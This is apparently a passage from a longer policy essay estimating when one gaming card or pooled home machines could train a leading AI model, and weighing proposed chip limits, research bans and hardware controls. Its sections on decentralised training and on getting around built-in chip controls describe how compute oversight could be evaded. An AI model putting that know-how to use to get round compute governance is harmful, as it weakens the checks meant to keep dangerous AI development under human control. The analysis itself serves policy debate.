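The best-known estimate, about 3x a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. A model makes smaller errors if it has more parameters or more training text, so they fitted a formula of this form:

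error = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective text)^β.

A language model's effective parameter and token counts are the actual counts multiplied by factors that grow by a constant percentage each year. These factors represent better methods, which make a newer model perform like an older one with more parameters and training data. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, so the product of the two factors is the total saving in computation. On the best fit, the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, with a plausible range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

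Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this one with a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of around 3x that researchers derived from the falling price of using open models. But the 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. It leaves out later stages, such as practice on reasoning problems, which have since become much more important.

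Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about 6x. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability. They then looked at families of models that a developer had trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Within a family, ability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of computation. Among leading models, the part of ability that extra computation didn't explain rose by 0.297 points a year. Better methods therefore saved a factor of

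e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The weak point is the 0.168, which is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models with four models in each. Taken separately, the families give rates of 5x, 4x and 20x, and the full range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) deals more directly with what home users might do. It estimates how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an ability falls after a model first reaches it. The MIRI researcher chose a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, the researcher listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the computation needed fell 16x a year. The fall was 57x in an average that gave more weight to the lines the researcher trusted,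 which the title rounds to 60x. The researcher expected a fall of 20x over the following year, with an 80% chance of a fall between 2x and 200x.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted each trend line to at most eight models, and its rates for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x per year. One critic thought this spread made the method look unreliable, and suspected that two unusually inefficient models had inflated the average. The researcher repeated the analysis without them and got 16x and 44x, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests, but agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress. Reasoning models also score better by computing for longer over each answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

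Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and puts the rate at about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. One simple comparison implies a lower rate of 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge.

### Shrinking a leading model's training to one card

At 40% of its top 16-bit speed, one RTX 5090 performs

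2 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

in a year. By the formula above, that is enough to train a model with 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens.

The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 200,000 times as much. Such runs are becoming common. Epoch AI dates the first one above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and expects about 30 notable models above that size by the start of 2027. If hardware stays the same and methods improve at a constant rate, the number of years before one card could do the same job in a year is

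ln(200,000) / ln(yearly rate).

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Years until one RTX 5090 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training only | 11 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues (2025), many benchmarks | 7 |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess | 5 |
| 16x | MIRI, median for catching up | 4.4 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average for catching up | 3 |

Counting from the middle of 2025, these waits end between 2028 and 2036.

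The wait depends much more on the rate than on the other assumptions. The card's fastest 8-bit mode is four times as fast as its 16-bit mode. If training worked equally well in 8-bit, using that mode would shorten the wait by 15 months at 3x and four months at 60x. Having 50 cards would shorten it by three and a half years at 3x and one year at 60x. Raising the target to 10^29 FLOP, Forethought's figure for a hypothetical GPT-6, would add almost five years at 3x but little more than one at 60x.

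A strong open-weight model would be easier to train. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which about 1,500 RTX 5090s could perform in a year. The critic of MIRI's estimate forecast that a year after the release somebody would match the model's score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 120 cards a year. A small firm could buy 120 cards but would struggle to make them work together as well as a data centre does.

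None of these targets is known to be capable of causing human extinction. The leading models of 2025 did not cause it, so a home-made copy of one would not be expected to either. The table is relevant to extinction only if an AI that could cause it needs no more computation than these targets, or if the trend continues well beyond them.

### Why the trend may not reach a home computer

Nobody has observed a reduction close to 200,000-fold. If the trend in the 2024 study held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in computation over that period. But Ho and colleagues found no pair of models in their data that differed by even 10,000 times. They warned that their work offers no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones, now or in the future.

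One reason for doubt is that switching from LSTMs to transformers helps large training runs much more than small ones, according to the MIT paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements had cut computation by less than half. Their savings also overlapped, so multiplying them together predicted a total gain of 21.7x over an older LSTM network, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Even after allowing for methods they had not tested, the researchers estimated that small runs became less than 100x more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

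They attribute the missing gains to the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training text, both of which became more valuable as runs grew. Developers were making their runs about four times larger each year, so they got more out of these changes each year without inventing anything new. Someone who trains on the same gaming card every year would miss that part of the progress. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply an improvement of 2.23x a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, it would take 15 years before one card could match a leading run of 2025.

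This result is suggestive, but the experiments were tiny. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so applying the result to 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating more than a million times beyond the data. A year of training on an RTX 5090 would also use at least 25,000 times as much compute as those runs, so someone training at home would get some of the gains that very small runs miss.

Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data. Epoch AI points out that progress of 10x a year would imply a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. Developers now filter their text carefully and generate much of it with other models. Surge AI, which supplies training data, took in over $1 billion in a year, so a hobbyist can't count on getting such data free.

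The cheapest training data may be the answers of a stronger model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computation. Estimates of efficiency usually include only the computation used to train the small model, not the large one. Distillation can therefore make catching up seem to need very little computation, but it doesn't help anyone go beyond the best existing model. A hobbyist could use it to reproduce a dangerous AI if the original's owner let people collect its answers, but somebody would have to build the original first, presumably in a data centre.

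Progress could also become much faster than any rate in the table if AI takes over AI research. The Epoch AI essay argues that this probably would not lead to runaway improvement, because researchers may need ever larger training runs to benefit from new methods. It still gives a roughly 15% chance that this would produce a 100,000-fold gain in a single year. Such a gain would nearly close the gap between one card and a leading run of 2025, though it would probably happen first inside a large company.

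### Pooling machines over the internet

Decentralised training means training one model on machines in many places, joined by ordinary internet links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5, in which one company coordinated several of its own sites. A regulator can find a company's data centres but might not notice thousands of volunteers pooling their computers.

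The main technical obstacle to training on pooled home machines is slow internet. In ordinary training, each machine works on part of a batch of text, then they all exchange corrections to the model before starting the next batch. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), home connections typically upload about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years.

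Engineers reduce the traffic mainly by having the machines exchange data less often. Each participant trains a separate copy of the model for up to 500 steps before they combine the results, which cuts communication up to 500-fold for a small loss of quality. Engineers can also shrink each exchange by rounding the corrections to the model or sending only the most important ones. Some projects instead divide the model between machines, so gaming cards can help train a model far too big for any one of them. Dividing a model becomes more practical as it gets larger, because the computation grows faster than the data the machines have to exchange.

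These savings make training less efficient. In one set of experiments, going from one participant to eight worsened the model as much as cutting computation by a third. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

Gaming cards are better suited to a later stage of training, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its best attempts. Most of the work is generating the attempts (inference), which machines can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model while they wait for a new one. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model. Pooled home computers may therefore be more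 useful for improving a published model than for training one from scratch.

By the end of 2025, the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. One of them trained Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters. That run would have taken 24 RTX 5090s a year at 40% of full speed. Byrnes estimates that a human brain does the same amount of computation in growing from a baby into a young engineer. INTELLECT-1 fell short of an engineer's abilities and was about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another developer had trained centrally with similar computation. If Byrnes is right about the brain, small projects already have enough hardware to train a model as capable as an engineer, but they lack the method.

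The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for leading runs. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that its organisers could gather enough machines. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At that rate, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's, would take 100 days. The machines that maintain Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

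From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their present growth rate could last three to six years. That seems too long, because at 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Leading runs would grow about 100-fold in that time and would still be around 20 times larger than decentralised ones. Epoch AI also does not expect decentralised training to catch up with the leading runs this decade.

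The gap between decentralised and leading training runs shows little sign of closing yet. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten still put the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of the size of a leading one, although Epoch AI's growth rates would have more than halved the gap by then. The 0.1% figure is rounded and may be out of date. Astral Codex Ten adds that the run used AI chips in different places, so it is weak evidence about gaming cards.

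### How many home machines it would take

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy 200,000 RTX 5090s for a year if slow connections caused no losses. The sixfold penalty for 10,000 participants would raise that to 1.2 million cards, and the penalty would probably be higher with so many more participants. The cards would draw up to 690 megawatts, as much as a large data centre, but this would be hard to detect if it were spread over a million homes. Recruiting a million owners in secret would be much harder than hiding the power use.

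Astral Codex Ten reports a figure from Plan A that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. This is reassuring about a secret project built from ordinary devices, but less so about one built from the best gaming cards. Most phones and laptops are much slower than an RTX 5090, so an organiser who recruited only owners of powerful cards could use far fewer machines.

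Better training methods would also reduce the number of cards needed. If methods became 10x more efficient each year and the penalty stayed the same, the 1.2 million cards would fall to 1,200 in three years. At 3x a year, they would fall to about 44,000. Pooling therefore means consumer hardware could match a given model sooner, because the organisers don't have to wait until a single card is enough.

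Distributed training is a problem for laws that apply only to large data centres. MIRI researchers concluded in 2026 that limiting the size of chip clusters would not be enough on its own to prevent it. Epoch AI similarly expects decentralised projects to limit what such laws can control. For now, the models these projects can train are much less powerful than the ones that worry people most.

### Better methods from small experiments

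People might discover on home computers how to train a powerful model with little computing power, even if nobody trains one at home. Some critics of hardware limits argue that better methods come from many small training runs, whereas most proposed limits apply to a few very large ones. A reader of the AI Futures Project's plan warned that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware, unless someone also restricted their communication.

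The history of the transformer gives this argument some support. Gundlach and colleagues could measure its advantage over LSTMs in runs of 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP. At 40% of full speed, an RTX 5090 would finish the smaller run in 12 seconds and the larger one in about six minutes. Once someone had thought of the transformer, a gaming card would therefore have been enough to show that the most important improvement of the past decade worked, and that it worked better as runs grew. In a year, the card could do about 2,500 runs of 10^18 FLOP, the largest size in their experiments.

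Small runs can also mislead researchers. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text, but it gave too little weight to text. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of their experiments, and a team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Good methods can also fail at small scale. Training on reasoning problems probably wouldn't have helped a model as weak as GPT-2, so anyone who tested it there might have given up on one of the most useful methods of recent years.

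A hobbyist could therefore find a promising method but might not be able to tell whether it would produce a powerful AI. This matters less if the method is supposed to work on a gaming card, because the hobbyist could test it at full size. Byrnes's unknown brain-like method could be tested this way, but most of the improvements to language models so far could not.

In *Additional research for Plan A*, a researcher at the AI Futures Project explains that methods, unlike computing power, leak to secret projects. Plan A would therefore let legal AI projects use more and more chips while tightly limiting progress in methods. A secret project that obtained every published method would then still have far too few chips to keep up. A reader asked what would stop such a project from rediscovering the forbidden methods. Its small supply of chips would slow it down but wouldn't prevent small experiments.

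Making all computing more expensive would also raise the cost of the experiments researchers run to find better methods. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that researchers find these methods through far more trial and error than they admit in their papers, and that most discoveries would never have happened without cheaper computing. Another commenter thinks some experiments would not have gone ahead at twice the price.

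In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, research effort depends less strongly on computing power, and would fall by about a quarter if doubling the price halved the computing power available for experiments everywhere.

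## Proposed restrictions and their costs

None of the main proposals would take away the computers that ordinary households own today. They differ in how many graphics cards one person could own without inspection and whether shops could keep selling faster ones. Several would also restrict new AI models or AI research, which could affect hobbyists sooner than any limit on hardware.

### Plan A

Some rules on AI chips already exist, though hardly anyone outside the industry noticed them. According to Astral Codex Ten, in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and to have independent laboratories test the chips' speed.

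Plan A would go further by registering and inspecting the factories that make AI chips, the companies that buy them and the data centres that house them. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, and called it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

Consumer devices would be exempt from these rules unless production was heading for about twice its current level. Governments could then cap sales of ordinary consumer hardware and issue tradable permits up to the cap. Manufacturers would buy permits from one another and pass the cost on to customers, so the scheme would work like a tax. Alternatively, governments could have consumer chips redesigned so that they can't train AI, and leave the redesigned chips uncapped. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects manufacturers to redesign their chips and the tax to be brief.

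Under Plan A, a private owner would therefore keep every existing device and could buy more without a licence, though perhaps at a higher price. Alexander doesn't estimate how much higher. If people wanted to buy three million cards at the current price and the cap allowed two million, the price would have to rise until demand fell to two million.

A cap on total production would make it harder to gather the 5 to 10% of the world's devices that, according to Plan A, are needed to train a leading model. It would not stop a household from buying ten cards. Plan A's rules for consumer hardware therefore make sense only if a dangerous AI needs very many machines.

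Card owners would probably notice Plan A's ban on new open-weight models much sooner. From 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training them. Nobody would search for existing copies, so people could keep running the models they had, but they would stop getting better ones for the same card. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom but suggests that it may be small, since a company that has spent $10 billion on a model might not give it away even without a ban.

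Plan A would make companies publish the research behind their models in place of open weights, so that others with enough chips could build similar models. One critic pointed out that people might use the published methods to improve open-weight models they already had, perhaps to a dangerous level. This is a serious problem for the plan because improving an existing model takes far less hardware than training a new one.

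### MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI in November 2025 would require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit, which would limit what one owner could keep at home. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly so that hobbyists wouldn't exceed it by accident.

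Gaming cards could count towards the limit. The draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs, and may include hardware that people can repurpose for AI. It measures capacity either by speed in 16-bit arithmetic or by total processing performance, the score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The two measures agree for an H100 but not for an RTX 5090, which scores better in 8-bit arithmetic. By speed, the limit is

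15,840 ÷ 209.5 ≈ 75.6,

or 75 cards. By score, it is

253,440 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 37.8,

or 37 cards. At the launch price, 75 cards would cost about $150,000, and they would draw 43 kilowatts at full power.

Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, had very fast connections between them, or were networked to work together. A volunteer project that pooled 76 RTX 5090s over the internet would therefore break the limit even if each volunteer owned only one. Somebody with too many cards in one place could move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, because many people already rent computers that way.

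The draft also limits training. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22, with American and Chinese inspectors on site. People could do smaller runs without reporting them. At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, one RTX 5090 would need nearly four years to reach 10^22 FLOP, so its owner could train any model the card could handle. Seventy-five cards would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and the 10^24 limit in five years.

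Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, which one gaming card would take about 38 years to reach. Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't stop people from using published weights, but think governments can prevent large modifications. An attacker who needed only a small modification could make it legally, so the agreement would offer little protection against the misuse of published models at home.

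### What counts as an AI chip

For gamers, the definition of an AI chip could matter more than the number 16. The draft would ban the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. If gaming cards counted, Nvidia could not develop a successor to the RTX 5090 while the agreement lasted, which might be decades. The draft would also have inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory to its installation in a declared facility. Read literally, this rule would keep new gaming cards out of homes.

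Scher and colleagues don't seem to want that. In their notes, they ask governments only for a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. One RTX 5090 would fall below that level, but five would exceed it. They leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex.

A critic complained that the chip section of the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* understated the effect on gaming cards by comparing H100s with ordinary processors. A contributor to the section agreed that an H100 is probably less than ten times as good as a top gaming card, and expected desktop GPUs marketed for AI to count as AI chips. The contributor wrote that banning the best gaming cards would be "not so bad", but that banning laptops would be "very costly / impossible". The contributor held these opinions only weakly and would leave the decision to the agreement's technical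 staff.

The director of the technical staff could lower the limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. The United States and China would have to approve any extension. Scher and colleagues already say the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents.

People in countries that refused to join would face stricter rules. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips, which could include those in phones and laptops.

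### Eight H100s

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, they add that limiting hardware would not be enough for long. Even if nobody could build new language models, people could study existing ones, learn something about how intelligence works, and invent methods that need less hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to ban research.

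The table converts each limit into gaming cards, assuming that regulators would count them in the same way as H100s.

| Proposal | Cards per owner, by 16-bit speed | Cards per owner, by performance score | New gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | No limit | No limit | On sale, perhaps taxed or redesigned |
| Scher and colleagues | 75 | 37 | Depends on the definition of an AI chip |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 37 | 18 | Not specified |
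| Dismantling the supply chain | No limit on existing cards | No limit on existing cards | Probably none |

Even 18 cards, the lowest figure, would cost $36,000 at the launch price and draw over 10 kilowatts, and very few people own that many. These limits would restrict small firms, university groups and a few wealthy enthusiasts, but they would not stop anyone from building a fatal AI if a handful of cards were enough.

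### Dismantling the supply chain

The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. It argues that this is practical because there is "really just one" maker of the most advanced chips, TSMC. Once TSMC's factories were gone, governments would only have to stop anyone from building new ones, which would be easier than checking what millions of chips were doing.

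Households could keep their existing cards but would struggle to replace them. Scher and colleagues note that some of the processes used for AI chips also produce phone chips, so closing the factories would affect far more than AI. Another supporter would also destroy the machines that print circuits and break up the engineering teams so that their knowledge was lost. This supporter expected a stock-market crash but little harm outside the AI industry. That seems optimistic, because the plan could also end the supply of new phones. A member of the Plan A team was gloomier and imagined a future in which people had "learned to live without computers".

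The same team member warned that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs might have an important advantage if everyone else had lost their chips. Under Plan A, it would gain little, because legal data centres would have far more. Scher and colleagues also prefer to let chip production continue under monitoring, but their reason is that people could put the new chips to good use. They would stop production only where monitoring proved impossible.

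### Whether a redesign could work

Many readers of Alexander's essay on chip regulation did not believe that manufacturers could make a consumer chip unable to train AI. Games and neural networks rely on the same arithmetic, so a chip that couldn't do that arithmetic would hardly be useful. Manufacturers could instead add software that detects and stops training, but it would have to monitor everything the owner ran.

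Defenders replied that a redesign only has to make training impractical. AI chips can multiply larger blocks of numbers at once than games need, so manufacturers might give gaming cards smaller circuits. One reader believed that games use blocks of 4 × 4 × 16, while an H100 handles blocks of up to 16 × 16 × 16. The reader doubted the difference would stop anyone, and asked how smaller circuits would affect video editing or protein research.

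Limiting how chips connect to one another looks more promising than limiting their arithmetic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes built-in controls that could restrict how many AI chips an owner can link together. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster links than inference does, so chips joined by slow cables may be able to run a model but not train one. Gaming rarely requires more than one card, and the RTX 5090 already lacks Nvidia's fastest link, so a stricter limit would have little effect on most gamers.

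Redesigning cards to limit their connections could make pooled cards less dangerous, but it would not help if one card were enough to train a fatal AI, because that card would not need to exchange data with others. It would also be less effective against training methods in which machines rarely exchange data.

Built-in controls would also take time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable government, and manufacturers would then have to produce the new chips. Hobbyists are less capable than a government, but there are millions of them, and one could publish a way around the controls for everyone else.

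### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia opposes controls that would let someone disable a GPU remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as games consoles, so an attacker who learned to trigger such a switch could do great harm.

Nvidia's example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages but let the government read them with keys held in reserve. Researchers found flaws that would have let others tamper with the system, and the government's key damaged users' trust. Nvidia distinguishes this from software that remotely erases a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use that software and controls it.

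Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, so it has a financial reason to oppose restrictions, but its security argument is sound regardless. The argument applies to part of Plan A, which would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any registered data centre. Alexander doesn't propose such a switch for home computers. The argument is also weak against a card that simply lacks fast connections, because there would be no key for an attacker to steal.

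### Control over one's own computer

Some owners object to any built-in restriction because they want to decide what their computers do. One reader of Alexander's essay, who runs a home computer built from old server parts, would accept chip regulation only if it exempted anything a normal 120-volt socket could power. An American socket typically supplies up to 1,800 watts, which is enough for two RTX 5090s and the rest of the computer.

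The limits in the table are much more generous than that. However, the reader also wanted a guarantee that better technology would not eventually bring home machines under the rules, and a limit that falls as methods improve makes it more likely that they will be covered.

Another reader would rather go back to the computers of 10 or 20 years ago than own a modern one with some functions disabled. People who feel this way might accept Plan A's tax on new hardware more readily than a redesign, although Alexander presents the redesign as the gentler option because it would end the tax.

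Others think a few hobbyists' preferences should hardly count when everyone's survival is at stake. This would be a good reply if restricting home computers were known to reduce the danger by much. Some evidence suggests that today's gaming cards are of little use for training. One owner who considered renting out an RTX 4070 for AI training found it would earn only a few dollars a month, barely more than the electricity would cost.

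Renting computing power in a data centre could replace some of what owners lost, and might satisfy a film editor who only wants faster results. But some people already resent having to rent games and storage from large companies. Renting would also take away the privacy of running a model at home, which some people do to avoid sharing medical records with a company.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

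Alexander compares Plan A's rules for AI chips with the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register, accept inspections and guard against theft. A month's supply still costs only $14, and the rules haven't turned the country into a police state. He admits the rules cause doctors and patients a great deal of aggravation, including missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages.

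Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. His first guess was a move from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted guessed from the 20th to the 95th. All these figures are impressions rather than measurements. Alexander is also not a neutral judge, since he says in *Introducing Plan A* that some of his writing went into the plan.

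Readers objected that AI chips are only optimised versions of hardware that billions of people own. If the law set a performance limit, manufacturers would design chips just below it, and these would become the cheapest legal way to train AI. Regulators would then have to widen the definition of a restricted chip, possibly until it covered almost every computer.

One defender replied that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time. American food regulators, for example, object to apple butter with an average of four or more rodent hairs per 100 grams. A critic answered that chipmakers, unlike apple butter producers, would profit from getting as close to the limit as they could.

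Alexander's comparison works well for AI chips, which a few factories sell to a small number of large buyers, but less well for gaming cards. Pharmacies must record each patient's Xanax purchases in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. To enforce a limit on how many gaming cards a person could own, governments would need similar records for a product that people can now buy anonymously. Plan A avoids the need for such records by limiting total production.

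### Surveillance

Alexander answers fears of a surveillance state by pointing out that nobody would inspect home computers under Plan A. There would be no new open-weight models because companies would have stopped training them, and a tax on hardware doesn't require knowing what buyers do with it.

He adds that companies already watch people closely. Before a shooting in Canada that killed eight people, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, and the company decided not to. Plan A would stop AI companies from keeping records of consumers' conversations, so in this respect people would have more privacy than they do now. Some readers replied, correctly, that existing surveillance is also bad and doesn't justify adding more, but this doesn't show that Plan A would add much surveillance of people at home.

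MIRI's agreement would require more investigation, because governments would have to find groups of chips that their owners might hide. Scher and colleagues suggest finding them through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly hard to enforce.

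Finding small groups of gaming cards would be harder still. Seventy-six RTX 5090s in one house would draw about 44 kilowatts, which might attract attention, but six would draw no more power than two or three electric heaters. Governments would have to rely mainly on purchase records, informers or searches to enforce a limit of five cards.

A ban on research would also mean monitoring people. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is a manageable number, but that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If someone could discover a dangerous method on a home computer, governments could not safely assume that person would be one of the 5,000.

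### Who would hold the power

Any permit system gives power to whoever controls it. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. Foreign inspectors might get less physical access to military and intelligence facilities than to other data centres. A private citizen with 76 gaming cards could therefore face more intrusive inspections than an army with thousands of AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries might see this unequal treatment as unfair.

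Plan A argues that power would be even more concentrated without an agreement, because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. The plan aims to spread power by letting many companies reach the same permitted level of AI. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. Alexander is less confident, and worries that a government might adopt the ban on open-weight models but leave out the requirement to publish research.

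These replies are about who controls the most powerful AI, so they support limits on data centres but not on gaming cards. A person who runs a modest model at home does not threaten the balance of power between companies and governments, and taking away the card would make that person more dependent on both.

### Restrictions that create new dangers

A specialist who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips argues that severe controls could do more harm than they prevent. Whoever ran them would hold enormous power, and a leader who wanted to escape democratic limits might use it to rule permanently. The specialist thinks such rule could be worse than extinction because it could involve vast suffering.

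This critic also rejects comparisons with uranium. Large amounts of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and governments can control the fuel without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses. The critic spent months looking for a way to detect only dangerous uses while protecting other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The critic still supports some export controls and identity checks on buyers.

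MIRI's draft partly avoids the problem by regulating the quantity of chips, so nobody has to know how chips below the limit are used. This protects small owners well while the limit is high, but less so whenever it is lowered. The objection remains strong for data centres, because inspectors would have to find out what their chips were being used for.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely controls on AI chips are to produce a permanent dictatorship. The risk presumably depends on how many people the controls cover and how much the authorities must know about them. On both counts, rules for a few hundred data centres are safer than rules for millions of homes.

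### Whether control would have to keep growing

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose argued that a lasting pause on AI would need ever-wider control. As methods and chips improved, governments that began by restricting the largest training runs would have to restrict small clusters too, and eventually home computers.

By MIRI's numbers, this could happen quickly. If the computation needed for a dangerous AI fell threefold a year, keeping a limit of 75 gaming cards equally strict would mean lowering it within ten years to about one eight-hundredth of a card, which is less computing power than many phones have. At 2.23-fold a year, the slower rate that Epoch AI derived for smaller training runs, the limit would have to fall to about one fortieth of a card.

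If the limit began with a large margin of safety, governments could wait before lowering it, but this would only postpone the problem Barnett and Belrose describe. One critic of MIRI's proposal calculated that 16 H100s running at half speed would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, and therefore thought the limit too strict. If methods improved threefold a year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in two years after about six years of improvement. If methods improved tenfold a year, they could do so after three.

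The ban on research proposed by Scher and colleagues is meant to let the limit on hardware stay where it is. But governments would then be controlling research as well as chips, so the objection is partly right. This would be a good trade for the public if the ban affected only a few thousand researchers, but a much worse one if it had to cover everyone able to experiment on a gaming card.

Plan A would instead make the restrictions temporary. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that an agreement would become impossible to verify once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few such computers. Stopping progress completely might require measures that look authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown. The plan therefore aims to solve the safety problems by about 2040, before small machines become dangerous. One supporter of a slower approach thinks heavily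 restricting the supply of chips could gain 15 to 30 years, even if methods kept improving.

Plan A can tolerate some hidden hardware. It expects to locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and calculates that a secret Chinese project using the remaining 1.5% of that country's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. On this estimate, a hobbyist with ten graphics cards would pose almost no additional risk. The estimate would be badly wrong if somebody discovered how to reach an intelligence explosion with only a few cards, and Plan A has no rule for consumer hardware that would stop them.

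## What earlier controls on consumer chips achieved

No government has restricted graphics cards to prevent human extinction, but there have been controls on them for other reasons. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card that it had deliberately made worse at mining cryptocurrency, and since 2023 the United States has controlled exports of the most powerful gaming cards. Both controls were meant to reduce the number of cards going to certain users, but some of those users got around them.

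### The export rule that caught the RTX 4090

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, introduced export controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the aim as restricting China's access to technology that would modernise its armed forces.

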